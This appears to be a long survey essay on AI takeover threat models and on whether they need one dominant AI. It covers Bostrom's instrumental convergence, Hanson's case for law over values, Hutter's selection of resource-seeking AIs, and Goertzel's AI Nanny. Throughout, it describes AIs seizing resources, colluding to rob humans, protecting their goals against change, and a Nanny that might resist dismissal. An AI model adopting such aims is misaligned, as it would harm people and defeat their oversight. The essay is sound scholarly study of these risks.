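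Another reader asked whether an AI would sacrifice itself to save two others from its clan "with similar goals". It should if all three have the goal of bringing about the same state of the world and can do equally useful work. If their goals are only similar, the answer depends on how much the first AI would lose when the others pursue their own versions of the goal. Muehlhauser and Salamon avoided this difficulty by limiting their claim about clans to AIs with shared goals, and they didn't estimate how often near-copies would share goals.

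### Bostrom's special case

Bostrom was the most careful of these writers about which arguments need a single agent. His paper defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. It also defends the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate aims are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

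Neither thesis depends on how many agents there are. The number first matters when Bostrom asks how strongly an agent would want more intelligence. He answers that more intelligence could be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent could "potentially obtain a decisive advantage" and shape the future of life from Earth as it preferred. He concludes that the agent would place a very high value on improving its mind "at least in this special case". He does not claim that the first superintelligence will control the future, or that an agent among many equals would be as eager to improve itself.

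The condition about unbounded goals also matters, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gains a great deal from controlling the future, while one that wants only 32 gains very little. Bostrom noted that even the second AI might go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32. But each check would be worth less than the last, so a serious risk of losing a fight with a rival might stop it.

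Bostrom's most dramatic prediction is explicitly about a "superintelligent singleton", an agent that faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition. For a very wide range of final goals, it would have reason to send out self-copying spacecraft and turn everything they could reach to its own use. Bostrom warned that competition might change this, because an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken the resources within reach. He added that uncertainty about whether other superintelligences exist brings in strategic considerations "that we do not currently fully comprehend". Competition could also make the expansion faster, as in Hanson's race to colonise space, so roughly the same region might be colonised with or without a singleton.

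Rivals would also give an AI a reason to change its final goals, which a singleton would have much less often. Bostrom thought an agent would normally protect its goals, because its future self will pursue them only if it still has them. But an agent that others can't trust may miss out on profitable deals. So it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let potential partners inspect its code to confirm the change. Agents that could change their goals openly in this way could enforce agreements without a court or a police force.

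This makes a stable balance among several superintelligences easier to imagine, but such a balance might not be good for people. Humans can't rewrite their final goals or open their brains for inspection, so the AIs would have more reason to trust one another than to trust a human government.

### Which conclusions need a winner

A conclusion depends on there being one dominant AI if it no longer follows when several AIs of about equal strength have different goals. By this test, the surveys' main conclusions divide as follows.

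| Conclusion | Needs a winner? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI with the right goals secures the future (Muehlhauser and Salamon) | Yes | It has to be able to stop every harmful AI |
| The first superintelligence could shape the whole future (Bostrom) | Yes | Equal rivals could resist it |
| A mistaken moral theory would govern the whole universe (Muehlhauser and Helm) | Yes | An AI with another theory could hold part of it |
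| Human values are hard to specify (Muehlhauser and Helm) | No | The difficulty comes from human psychology |
| High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals (Bostrom) | No | It is true of each AI separately |
| AIs would seek far more resources than they strictly need (Bostrom) | Mostly no | Resources help with most goals, though rivals can make them costly to get |
| Humans lose their bargaining power (Muehlhauser and Salamon) | Mostly no | The AIs could be stronger than humans as a group |

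Muehlhauser and Helm's evidence shows why the difficulty of specifying values doesn't depend on the number of AIs. In one experiment they described, researchers asked men to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Very few noticed, and those who didn't gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. If people understand their own preferences this poorly, every laboratory that tries to write those preferences down will have the same trouble. It could be worse with many AIs, because more than one team has to succeed.

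One argument in the same chapter depends on the number of AIs more than it first appears to. Muehlhauser and Helm thought it pointless to restrain an AI with rules that aren't part of its goals, because the AI would treat the rules as obstacles and people would have to out-think it to enforce them. With several AIs, people might not have to out-think it, because another AI could enforce the rules. That AI would need a reason to do so, either from its own goals or from something people could offer it.

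A suggestion from one of Muehlhauser's readers has a similar condition. The reader proposed leaving an AI's values alone and changing its surroundings, so that it would see that working against human values was likely to hurt its own goals. That could work only while someone else is still strong enough to set back those goals, so the proposal fits a world without a dominant AI, or the time before there is one.

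Muehlhauser and Salamon's main practical advice was to speed up research on AI safety relative to research that makes AI more capable. This advice is sensible whether one AI dominates or many coexist, but different people would have to follow it in each case. If one AI dominates, the safety methods have to reach the leading project, and it matters less whether the others use them. If many coexist, the methods have to be cheap and public enough for every serious developer to adopt. Another reader warned that a group that gave up dangerous research on its own would let its competitors get ahead, and that a worldwide agreement would be hard to reach. Both problems are worse in a winner-take-all race, because the group that holds back may lose everything.

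The claim about bargaining power is the most important one that holds even if no single AI becomes dominant. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that people would be no more able to negotiate with superintelligent machines than chimpanzees or dolphins are to negotiate with humans. Humans don't form a singleton and have fought one another throughout history, but their divisions have done very little to help chimpanzees. Sotala likewise described the danger from digital minds "as a group". If together they are better than humanity at getting what they want, and they want very different things, most people will probably dislike the result. He added that coalitions of such minds might keep each other in check until something broke the balance.

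Rivalry between AIs could still give people some power while it lasted. If two blocs of AIs each had 49% of the world's strength and humans had the remaining 2%, neither bloc would have a majority. Each would need the humans or the other bloc to form one, so in principle the humans would be as useful an ally as a bloc 24 times their size. But the two blocs could also make a deal with each other and leave the humans out. And if the blocs' strength doubled every month while human strength stayed the same, humans would have about 0.002% of the total after ten months, and could then decide the outcome only if the two blocs were almost exactly equal.

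## Hanson's replies of 2012 and the answers to them

Between 2009 and 2012 Hanson argued that humans could live among far more capable machines much as weak people live among stronger ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon feared that people would have no bargaining power against superintelligent machines, but weak people often keep what they own without bargaining for it. Few 90-year-olds could defend their homes against a gang of burglars, and they rarely have to, because other people enforce the law for them.

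### Law before values

Hanson made the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a blog post about what kind of "robots" people should want. He used the word for all kinds of AI. Most of his students wanted weak, low-status robots, and said that if Hanson became a robot, he should lose all human privileges. Two dozen experts at a workshop were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought the experts were missing the larger point.

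He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to know whether they could earn a living there, what things cost, and how safe they would be from theft and murder. Few would choose by looking up how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. People moving to retire would worry less about earning a living.

Hanson applied these tests to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be skilled and law-abiding, so that both sides gain from trade. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like the retired migrants, with few skills to sell, and will mainly need the robots to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots kept peace with them under the same law that the robots use among themselves.

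Hanson allowed that values would have some effect. Neighbours who love the same hiking trails make them more crowded, while neighbours with the same taste in food help keep the right shops open. Robots with votes might overturn the law, and very unhappy ones might revolt. But if robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, he wrote, people shouldn't care much what those wants are.

One reader asked why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too. Perhaps it is because outsiders can check obedience more easily. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson on the discussion website LessWrong, makes this point about companies. An inspector can find out, with some effort, whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, but nobody can find out whether its policy on them is the best one by the values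 of everyone concerned. An AI's customers would likewise be unable to check whether its values were the best ones, and would have to trust whoever built it.

The LessWrong post accepts that shared values would be better in principle, because an AI that wants you to be happy will do more for you than one that only trades with you. It concludes that values matter most if the first AI is so powerful that only its programmer has any influence, and that rules matter more if the rest of humanity still has a say. On this view, the dispute about law and values is largely about whether there will be one dominant AI.

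### Why robots might leave humans alone

Many of Hanson's readers wanted to know what would stop the robots from exterminating humans. He answered a day later in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He pointed out that people of working age could agree today to kill all retirees, or everyone over 100, and take their property, and he suggested several reasons why they don't, apart from conscience. Such a plan is costly to organise, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Victims who are well integrated into society would hear about it early, fight back, and propose other victims. He also repeated his point about emulations, that everyone who took part would have to wonder who would be next. He added that a second plan would be easier to organise than the first.

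Some invented figures show how this could protect humans. Suppose that AIs own 98% of all wealth and humans own 2%, and that a general collapse of property law would cost the AIs 30% of their wealth. Robbing the humans would gain the AIs 2% of all wealth but risk losing them about 29%, so it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a collapse was below about 7%. If humans owned only 0.01%, the chance would have to be below about one in 3,000. Humans would therefore become safer as their share of wealth shrank, as long as the chance of a collapse did not shrink with it.

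Hanson expected his reassurance to hold if robots stayed integrated into society and gained power gradually and peacefully, respecting the law at each step. One reader also disputed his premise that such attacks are rare, citing the genocides of the past 200 years.

### Chalmers's ants

Chalmers cited Hanson's 2009 post in a footnote to his 2010 paper and raised an "obvious worry" about it. The worry was that an AI much more powerful than humans, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. He added that the AI's own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants.

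Hanson could have granted the point about human laws, since he was relying on a law that the robots would also need among themselves. The point about ants is harder to answer. People have elaborate property laws that work well among themselves but don't protect ants, so a builder who would never put a foundation on a neighbour's land will dig up an ants' nest without a thought.

Ants never had legal standing, whereas humans would own most things before the machines arrived, under laws that the machines might inherit. This gives humans a better start than ants, but the machines might not keep them in that legal system afterwards.

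Hanson replied to the paper as a whole in April 2010, in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, where he divided the fear of robots into three parts. The first was an inherited fear of strangers. It made sense when people could keep peace only with those they knew, but trade, contracts and treaties now let very different people live together. The second was the fear of being outbid by the rich. Hanson thought different values could help here, since robots that prefer mountain views leave more sea views for humans. The third was the fear of war and theft, which he took seriously. He argued that people prevent these mostly by making commitments and monitoring one another, which depends little on shared values.

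To illustrate the second fear, he used the example of cars replacing horses. People who loved working with horses could expect lower relative wages, and the horses did far worse, because most could not earn enough to cover their keep. This example is awkward for Hanson, since humans among superintelligent machines might resemble the horses more than the people who worked with them. He could reply that horses had no savings and no right to own anything, whereas he advised people who feared for their descendants to have modest savings now and secure property rights later.

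In a postscript to the post, Hanson corrected readers who thought he saw nothing to fear. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include members of both groups. He also recommended that they use the same or similar institutions to keep peace among robots, among humans, and between the two.

### An old conflict between generations

In his commentary for the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, Hanson expanded these remarks into a longer argument. It starts from the growth of civilisation, which can now do far more than it once could at almost any task and has grown faster in each era. Hanson thought that if this continued, it would lead within a few centuries to what Chalmers called superintelligence, and that showing this required no special argument about machines that design machines. He wrote that civilisation is already as far above the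 humans of 100,000 years ago at many mental tasks as they were above a mouse.

The next step is to treat future machines as descendants, because they would come from humans and inherit much of their design, whatever they were made of. Unless everyone became equally capable, less capable older generations would live alongside more capable younger ones.

Older and younger generations have always competed for resources, and the old have often wanted the young to keep their religion, customs or loyalties. In his reply to Muehlhauser and Salamon, Hanson added that both conflicts get worse when change speeds up, because more then changes within each lifetime.

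People already have a partial remedy for the first conflict. They save during their working lives, and strangers mostly honour their claims when they are old, apart from losses to crime, fraud, taxes and hyperinflation. To address the second conflict, the old could leave money to the young on condition that the young keep certain loyalties. Courts now enforce few such conditions because people dislike letting the dead control the living.

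Hanson quoted his conclusion in a blog post, *Chalmers Reply #2*. He considered strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts the "most robust and promising" way to reduce conflict with superintelligent machines. If courts enforced these contracts consistently from now on, the practice might become so entrenched that later generations would fear violating it, since other contracts might then break down too. He thought this far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that a machine and all its successors would always have good values.

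Chalmers disputed the first step. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That might take people beyond the most intelligent humans now alive, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse. Chalmers complained that Hanson gave no argument for faster gains. This is a little unfair, because Hanson did appeal to the earlier jumps in growth, though those are weak evidence.

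The two men also measured different things. Hanson thought that the total capacity of civilisation mattered most for results such as curing disease. But a civilisation can become far more capable without its human members becoming more capable, and its total capacity does not show who controls it.

### What savings would be worth

Hanson expected very fast growth to make savings far more valuable. In 2008 he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the wealth of people who owned land or businesses supplying machines would grow about as fast as the economy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a blog post on the economics of automation, quotes one condition he set for rising human incomes, that "humans retain a constant fraction of capital".

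Take an economy that doubles every three months, as Hanson thought possible. It grows 16-fold in a year. A woman who owns $10,000 of shares spread across the whole economy, and spends none of it, has $160,000 after one year and $2.56 million after two. If she wants to spend $40,000 a year, she needs only about $14,400 of shares, because growth replaces what she spends. In an economy that doubles every 15 years she would need about $866,000, which is 60 times as much. (These figures assume that shares grow exactly as fast as the economy and that prices don't change.)

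Hanson had pointed out in 1994 that if faster emulations could build wealth faster, interest rates would rise with their speed. Slower people would then be much more tempted to save than to spend.

But prices might well change. The woman who spends nothing keeps the same share of the economy. If the price of land also doubles every three months, her $2.56 million will buy the same plot by the sea that $10,000 would have bought at the start. The woman who lives on the growth of her $14,400 is worse off, because after two years her share is 1/256 of what it was. She can still buy anything that factories make more cheaply each year, but she may struggle to afford food if AIs are bidding for the farmland. Someone who starts with no money to invest gains nothing from the doublings.

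The claims also have to survive.

| What happens to a $10,000 claim | Value after two years | Share of the economy compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is in shares, and everyone honours it | $2,560,000 | The same |
| It is in shares, and a tax takes half of all human holdings every three months | $10,000 | 1/256 |
| It is a loan at a fixed 5% a year | $11,025 | About 1/232 |
| The AIs cancel all human claims | $0 | None |

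Nobody breaks a contract in the second and third cases, because a legislature can pass the tax and the borrower repays the loan in full. One of Hanson's readers added that hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth. Hyperinflation would ruin a lender who had agreed to a fixed sum, but might do less harm to someone who owned shares in the machines. Keeping contracts is therefore enough to protect humans only if they hold the right kind of claim and have some safeguard against being taxed out of it.

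Another problem is whether financial claims would last long enough. Ten years at this pace would contain 40 doublings, the same number as 600 years at today's pace, and very few financial claims from six centuries ago still pay anything. If laws and governments change as fast as the economy does, a human who retired at 60 would need a legal system more durable than almost any in history. Chalmers raised a similar doubt in 2010. He wondered whether a bank account with compound interest could pay future beings to reconstruct a dead person from records, but found it hard to know whether today's financial system would still be relevant after an intelligence explosion.

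Hanson kept to his view in a later book, where he described most humans as "enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments" (quoted in Econlib, 2016). An "em" is an emulation.

### Which AIs need contract law

In Hanson's account, AIs honour human claims because they fear for their other contracts. That fear can only deter AIs that have contracts with one another. A single AI in control of the whole economy would have nobody to buy from or lend to. If it cancelled every human claim, no other agreement would be at risk, and no one could punish it. The same would be nearly true of a million copies that shared one goal.

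So the remedy works only in a multipolar world, and probably only if no AI or close alliance is stronger than all the others together. This fits Hanson's 2008 argument that trade and leaks would keep any one project from pulling far ahead. But people who rejected that argument had no reason to accept his advice about law. Hanson acknowledged in his commentary that contracts were not guaranteed to work in every scenario, and referred to Chalmers's footnote.

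A reader had reached a similar conclusion in the comments on *Prefer Law to Values*. This reader wrote that what people fear from robots is a singleton that oppresses everyone else, as rulers with swords did for thousands of years, and that fair markets might survive if many AIs competed and held one another to account. The reader therefore thought any law shared with robots must include effective ways to prevent centralised power. Hanson had asked mainly for secure property and peaceful ways to settle disputes, and neither would stop a very successful AI from lawfully buying up everything else.

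Even many competing AIs might not need the kind of law that protects humans. If they could guarantee their promises by showing one another their code, as Bostrom had suggested, human contracts could lapse without endangering contracts between AIs.

### "Value totalitarianism"

Hanson also wrote a short response to Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, printed in the same Springer volume. A later LessWrong post, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, reprints it in full. Hanson quoted their warning that machines that surpass humans at everything might destroy what humans value, but replaced the words for machines with "descendants". He thought the warning made just as much sense this way, and concluded that Muehlhauser and Salamon were worried about more capable successors with different values, and that it hardly mattered whether these were machines.

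Muehlhauser and Salamon preferred AIs with a transparent design and a clear utility function, a rule for ranking possible outcomes by preference. They wanted work on more capable AI to slow down worldwide until researchers knew how to build one with a stable and desirable utility function. Hanson compared this to political totalitarianism, in which a central power gives up economic growth to keep control of society. He wrote that "value totalitarians" would give up growth in capacity until they had complete control over the values of their successors.

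Hanson wrote that for the plan to work, transparent AI would have to be among the earliest kinds of AI and efficient enough to compete. Also, either every team would have to agree to use good values, or the first successful team would have to use them and then stop all the others. He doubted that this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power needed even to attempt it. He pointed out that people teach values to their children but are often revolted by the idea of children so thoroughly brainwashed that they can no longer question what they have learned. He still granted that the plan deserved consideration.

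Universal agreement is difficult even when almost everyone is willing. If 20 teams each have an independent 95% chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all of them do is only 36%. Relying on the first team to stop the others avoids this problem, but gives that team power over the whole world.

Hanson left out a third possibility, that most teams might agree and together restrain the few that refuse. His remedy needs something like this, because a law can bind a powerful AI only if a more powerful group enforces it. If that group could defeat any challenger and controlled property everywhere, it would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

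A group that enforces property law would still need much less surveillance than one that checks the values of every new AI, because it only has to detect and punish theft. But it usually acts after someone has broken the law, which is too late if the first violation is a surprise attack that succeeds.

The person who posted Hanson's response on LessWrong objected to the word "descendants". A computer virus or a nuclear weapon design could also be called a descendant, the poster argued, but nobody thinks it should have the freedom of a child. Hanson would need to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. The poster also rejected the comparison with brainwashing, because developers decide what an AI will value whether or not they choose a design that is friendly to humans.

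Two readers also raised objections. One wrote that human generations differ over matters such as which god to believe in, while an AI might differ from humans over whether to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware. The other thought Hanson had mistaken the chapter's remarks on brain-inspired AI for remarks about emulations. An emulation already has human values, so nobody needs to work out how to instill them.

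These objections weaken Hanson's claim that the problem is an old one, but they don't affect his point about the teams. The more alien an AI's values could be, the more it matters that every team gets them right or that someone can stop the teams that don't.

### What Chalmers, Muehlhauser and Salamon answered

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers argued that Hanson's comparison fails because AI+ systems would be much more powerful than humans. Humans might not be able to offer the AIs enough to outweigh the gains from taking another path, and the AIs might have little incentive to respect the existing human legal system. Both problems depend on what the AIs value. If their values are unlike human ones, how humans treat retirees is little evidence of how AIs would treat us. Even if their values are similar, Chalmers thought it far from clear that human rights would be safe, and he mentioned what has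 happened when human societies invaded the lands of indigenous peoples.

The first problem may be less serious than it looks. Retirees don't have much to offer young workers either, because they contributed decades ago and now depend on the law to collect. Humans could likewise invest in computers and AI companies while their money is still useful. But once an AI has the computers, it no longer gains anything directly by paying the investors. It will pay only if something makes it respect their claim, so the first problem turns into the second.

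Muehlhauser and Salamon answered Hanson's commentary on Chalmers in a footnote to their own chapter. They argued that this conflict differs from earlier ones because the entire human species could die out.

Hanson had already mentioned that in extreme cases a younger generation might exterminate an older one. But the footnote shows why a good record is not enough. If courts fail to protect one generation of pensioners, the next generation can reform the courts, whereas extinction can't be corrected. A remedy that works 95% of the time might be excellent for pensions, but used to prevent extinction, it would leave a one-in-20 chance of losing everyone. The footnote is therefore a reason to ask for more reliability than pension law has ever had, though it isn't evidence about how reliable contracts with AIs would be.

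### A law for AIs only

Neither side settled whether AIs could keep the law among themselves without extending its protection to humans. Hanson's argument depends on AIs seeing an attack on human property as a threat to their own. In his remark about ants, Chalmers assumed that they wouldn't, but he didn't argue for this.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, another LessWrong post, examines the question in more detail than either of them did. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. A strong AI might easily be able to rob one human, but it would then face all the other members, including other strong AIs.

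Two of the forces that hold such a group together don't depend on human kindness. First, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority, measured by power, to change sides at the same time, and anyone they approach may report them. Second, those who succeed will belong to a smaller group that has just shown its willingness to rob minorities. Compassion and conformity may also help keep people law-abiding, and AIs might lack both. The post suggests looking at how people treat minorities that most of them hate. It offers a guess, admittedly based on little research, that such groups usually fare much better than they would without law.

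The post also says this protection fails when one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, because it then has no majority to fear. Three AIs that together equal the rest could conspire much more easily than millions could. The most direct danger to humans is a clear dividing line between humans and AIs. If every AI expects the others to side with AIs, joining an attack on humans is safe. The attack may also look like a special case, because there is no equally obvious group to rob next.

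With a line like this, the chance that robbing humans would bring down the whole legal system might fall from several percent to almost nothing. By the earlier calculation, robbing humans would then be worthwhile even if they owned very little. The post therefore recommends having many different kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, so that nobody can say exactly where the line is. It also warns against giving humans and robots separate laws. Hanson had given similar advice in 2010.

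The history Chalmers alluded to suggests that such a line can last. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper, and the United States had guaranteed their land by treaty. In 1838 the government removed them anyway, relying on a later treaty that a small faction had signed without the Cherokee Nation's authority. American citizens went on enforcing contracts among themselves. Hanson could reply that the Cherokee were a separate nation, and that he had warned against separation. Still, the case shows that similar institutions may not be enough protection, and that breaking promises to outsiders need not weaken contracts at home.

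Humans could also lose everything without the AIs breaking any law. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined a world with 100 trillion AIs and 10 billion humans, where humans would have 0.01% of the votes. The AIs propose to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and causes fires. They would pay for a lifetime supply of oxygen for every existing being that needs it, but newcomers would have to buy their own at the market price. The AIs could honour every retirement contract, and humans might still die out because they couldn't afford air for their children.

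## A society of AIs or one AI to restrain the rest: Hutter and Goertzel, 2012

Hanson and his critics disagreed about whether AIs would respect human property, but they mostly took the AIs' goals as given. In the same symposium on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) which goals would last in a population of AIs, and concluded that competition would decide. Goertzel considered in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) whether to build one AI to stop people from creating more powerful ones.

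### Which goals would spread

Hutter imagined a virtual world, like the online world Second Life, whose inhabitants are emulations or other AIs. He thought it would probably resemble human society at first, with a very large number of individuals who have some freedom and who cooperate and compete. He called a society of interacting agents "the default scenario". Apart from the resemblance to human society, he gave no reason to expect many agents, and he didn't discuss whether one project might get far ahead of the rest.

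His argument about goals has five steps:

1. Designers can give the first AIs many different goals, but those AIs may build further AIs, and people eventually lose control of the process.
2. Computing power is limited, and however much there is, the AIs will soon use all of it.
3. AIs that have the goal of acquiring computing power tend to get more of it than AIs with other goals.
4. The successful AIs spread and the others perish.
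5. Before long, most of the population has the goal of competing for resources.

An invented example shows how little the acquisitive AIs' starting share matters. They double their computing power every month, while the other AIs multiply theirs by only 1.8 because they use some of it for other things. If the acquisitive AIs start with 1% of all computing power, they have half of it after 44 months. If they start with a millionth, which is 10,000 times less, they have half after 131 months, or about 11 years, which is only three times as long.

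Designers who want to fix an AI population's goals in advance would therefore have to keep the number of acquisitive AIs at zero. This may be possible, because selection needs variation and software, unlike living things, can copy itself exactly. If every AI passed on its goals unchanged and checked each copy for errors, selection would have no variation to act on. But all the AIs would have to do this, including those from careless laboratories.

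Selection also acts on what agents do, and agents with different final goals may do the same things. Bostrom argued in the same year that resources are useful for almost any final goal. An AI whose final goal is human flourishing could spend its first decades acquiring computers as aggressively as its rivals, and selection would not remove it. But it would have to put off helping humans until the competition ended, and humans might not survive that long. Hutter's argument is therefore better evidence about how AIs would behave under competition than about their final goals.

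Bostrom had worried in 2004 that competition might eliminate play, art and even consciousness, but Hutter sounded less troubled. He thought the virtual world would be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants, who would like fighting over resources but hate losing. They would limit their hostility only when that was in their interest. He compared this to present-day countries, which have mostly replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. Humans could not count on the same restraint unless they could still make attacking them a loss for the attacker.

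In Hutter's account, what happens to humans depends on how the virtual world grows. In an "inward" explosion, the AIs turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and people outside can't understand what they see but are left alone. In an "outward" explosion, the AIs turn more and more matter into computers. Humans then have to compete with them for resources and can probably only flee, until the expansion becomes too fast to escape. Hutter did not predict which kind would dominate, but his selection argument suggests the outward one. Agents that always want more computing power would have a reason to seek more matter once their computers were as efficient as physics allows, if not sooner.

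Hutter suggested that competition might end in a society of agents that approximate AIXI as closely as their computers allow. AIXI is a theoretical agent that he had defined mathematically and that no real computer can run. It is the most intelligent agent possible by a measure that averages performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Such a society would be multipolar even if all its members used the same program, because each would be maximising its own reward.

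Such a society might not stay multipolar, though. The intelligence measure runs from 0 to 1, and Hutter thought that near the top, a tiny advantage might determine an agent's survival or power. He compared this to races won by a split second in which the winner takes the whole prize, but admitted that the analogy was weak. If the analogy holds, one of many nearly equal AIs could become a singleton without ever having had a large lead in intelligence.

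### Cheap minds

Hutter expected the value of an individual life to fall long before any of this. He argued that people value life partly because a person is expensive to produce, raise and replace. Another copy of an AI or emulation would need only the computing power and memory to run it. He said governments would stop paying his own salary, for example, once a digital version of him could do the same research almost for free. He also asked why anyone would avoid a dangerous amusement if the worst outcome was restarting from yesterday's backup.

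Hutter concluded that it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, duplicate, modify or kill AIs if they were abundant or had backups, and that laws against experimenting on them might never appear. Low replacement cost is not enough to justify this conclusion. When a mind becomes cheap to replace, its employer has less reason to protect it, but the mind may want to go on living as much as before. Abundance is also no substitute for a backup, because deleting an emulation without one ends its life, however many similar minds exist.

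Chalmers wrote in his reply that Hutter's points about social consequences were well taken. He didn't mention that the selection argument fits badly with his own advice to give the first AIs good values. If competition among AIs decides which goals spread, those values would help only until others displaced them.

Hutter allowed for two exceptions. In one, a single powerful world government replaces competition with cooperation and quickly removes anyone who breaks the rules, perhaps sacrificing privacy and much individual freedom. In the other, the virtual world has only one inhabitant from the start. He thought both might be more peaceful, but set them aside. He also left open whether people could overcome evolutionary forces at all.

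### The AI Nanny

Goertzel presented his proposal in the 2012 paper as a way Chalmers's "motivational defeaters" might come about, since humanity might deliberately choose to delay superintelligence or prevent it forever. He had explained the idea at more length in a magazine essay the year before. In the essay, Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, he described an AI as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would choose whichever actions it calculated would best achieve an explicit set of goals:

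- It strongly resists changing those goals, and strongly resists raising its own intelligence quickly.
- It hands control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It helps to abolish disease, involuntary death, and shortages of things like food, water and housing.
- It prevents the development of technologies that would keep it from doing its job.
- It strongly resists any action whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
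- It listens when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel argued from four factual premises and one value judgement. The factual premises were that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, that people will be less and less able to watch for such dangers themselves, and that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good singularity. The value judgement was that a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. This is why the Nanny in the essay has a time limit, although the 2012 abstract also mentions a version that never steps down.

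Goertzel considered several alternatives to the Nanny. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel doubted that governments could enforce this. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the writer Bill McKibben wanted to give up much more, and Goertzel replied that if the United States stopped work on AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would need astounding breakthroughs. He called the Nanny odious, but he said the same of government, which he still thought people needed.

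While it was in charge, the Nanny would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. In 2010 Chalmers had pointed out that other AI+ systems might stop one that tried to create superintelligence. The Nanny would do this alone, so restraint would not depend on a favourable balance among rivals.

### Could it be built safely, and in time?

LessWrong's wiki page *Nanny AI* reports Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of Friendly AI. In his essay, Goertzel had answered a stronger claim, that the Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He found this implausible because a Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and the Nanny would hardly redesign itself. The Nanny also wouldn't need a final answer to what humanity should become, since people would have up to 200 years to work on one.

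All this would make the task easier, but the Nanny would still have to understand its instructions correctly while controlling most of the world's robots. "Involuntary death" and "a strong majority" leave a lot to interpretation. Goertzel admitted that this was a tough problem with no perfect solution. One of the Nanny's goals is to be open to correction, but he allowed that it might misinterpret that goal too. He thought explicit goals would be easier to install in the kind of AI he was working on than in one that closely imitated a human brain.

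If someone discovered a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took over, people could not undo the mistake. Goertzel's whole reply to this was "Oops." It isn't clear that the rule about majorities would let people dismiss the Nanny. If most people wanted it gone after 30 years, it might treat staying in charge as an action they opposed, or it might treat only its new policies as actions.

Goertzel also considered a paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which argued that AIs would tend to seek resources and power. He replied that Omohundro's arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no such competitors. His reply answers Hutter's selection argument but not Bostrom's argument about resources, which applies even to an AI without rivals. A Nanny that has to end disease and scarcity and monitor every laboratory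 could use almost unlimited resources.

*Narrow AI Nanny*, a later paper, objects that Goertzel's Nanny is still superintelligent and would be hard to control. It proposes a global surveillance system that uses only narrow AI, meaning programs that can do particular tasks but lack general intelligence. Whether Goertzel's Nanny counts as superintelligent depends partly on the definition. Goertzel compares the gap between the Nanny and humans to the gap between humans and apes, which is much smaller than the gap between humans and mice that Chalmers uses. The objection is still good, because few people would expect apes to keep control of a human.

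Chalmers himself worried that a Nanny would be obsolete by the time someone built it. He argued that a Nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time someone has a Nanny at level *n*, someone else will probably have an ordinary AI at level *n* + 1.

Suppose ordinary AI rises one level every 18 months, and turning an AI into a safe Nanny takes an extra two years. A project that reaches level *n* at the same time as its rivals will finish the Nanny six months after they reach level *n* + 1. To finish before they reach that level, the project would need a head start of more than six months or a way to shorten the extra work. It would then have to act quickly, because the Nanny could not raise its own intelligence fast enough to catch up.

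In his essay, Goertzel answered a similar question about how the Nanny would notice someone building a more intelligent AI. He compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison works if the Nanny is already in charge and the people it watches have only human abilities, but not if one of them already has an AI at level *n* + 1. A reader of the essay raised a similar objection, expecting several human-level AIs to appear at around the same time, some of them warlike.

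However, a more intelligent AI might not be able to beat the Nanny. If the Nanny already controlled the power stations and data centres, it might be able to switch off its rival while the rival was still confined to one laboratory.

Chalmers mentioned one solution, a worldwide Manhattan Project with far more resources than any competitor. He doubted that countries could coordinate this, and warned that a single breakaway project could lead to a worse outcome than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. Goertzel had accepted that installing the Nanny would take either close cooperation among the most powerful governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. The second route would look to every other government like an attempt to take over the world. He acknowledged that the builders might also program the Nanny to obey only them, and recommended an open, international and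 democratic project to make this less likely.

### When a race favours haste

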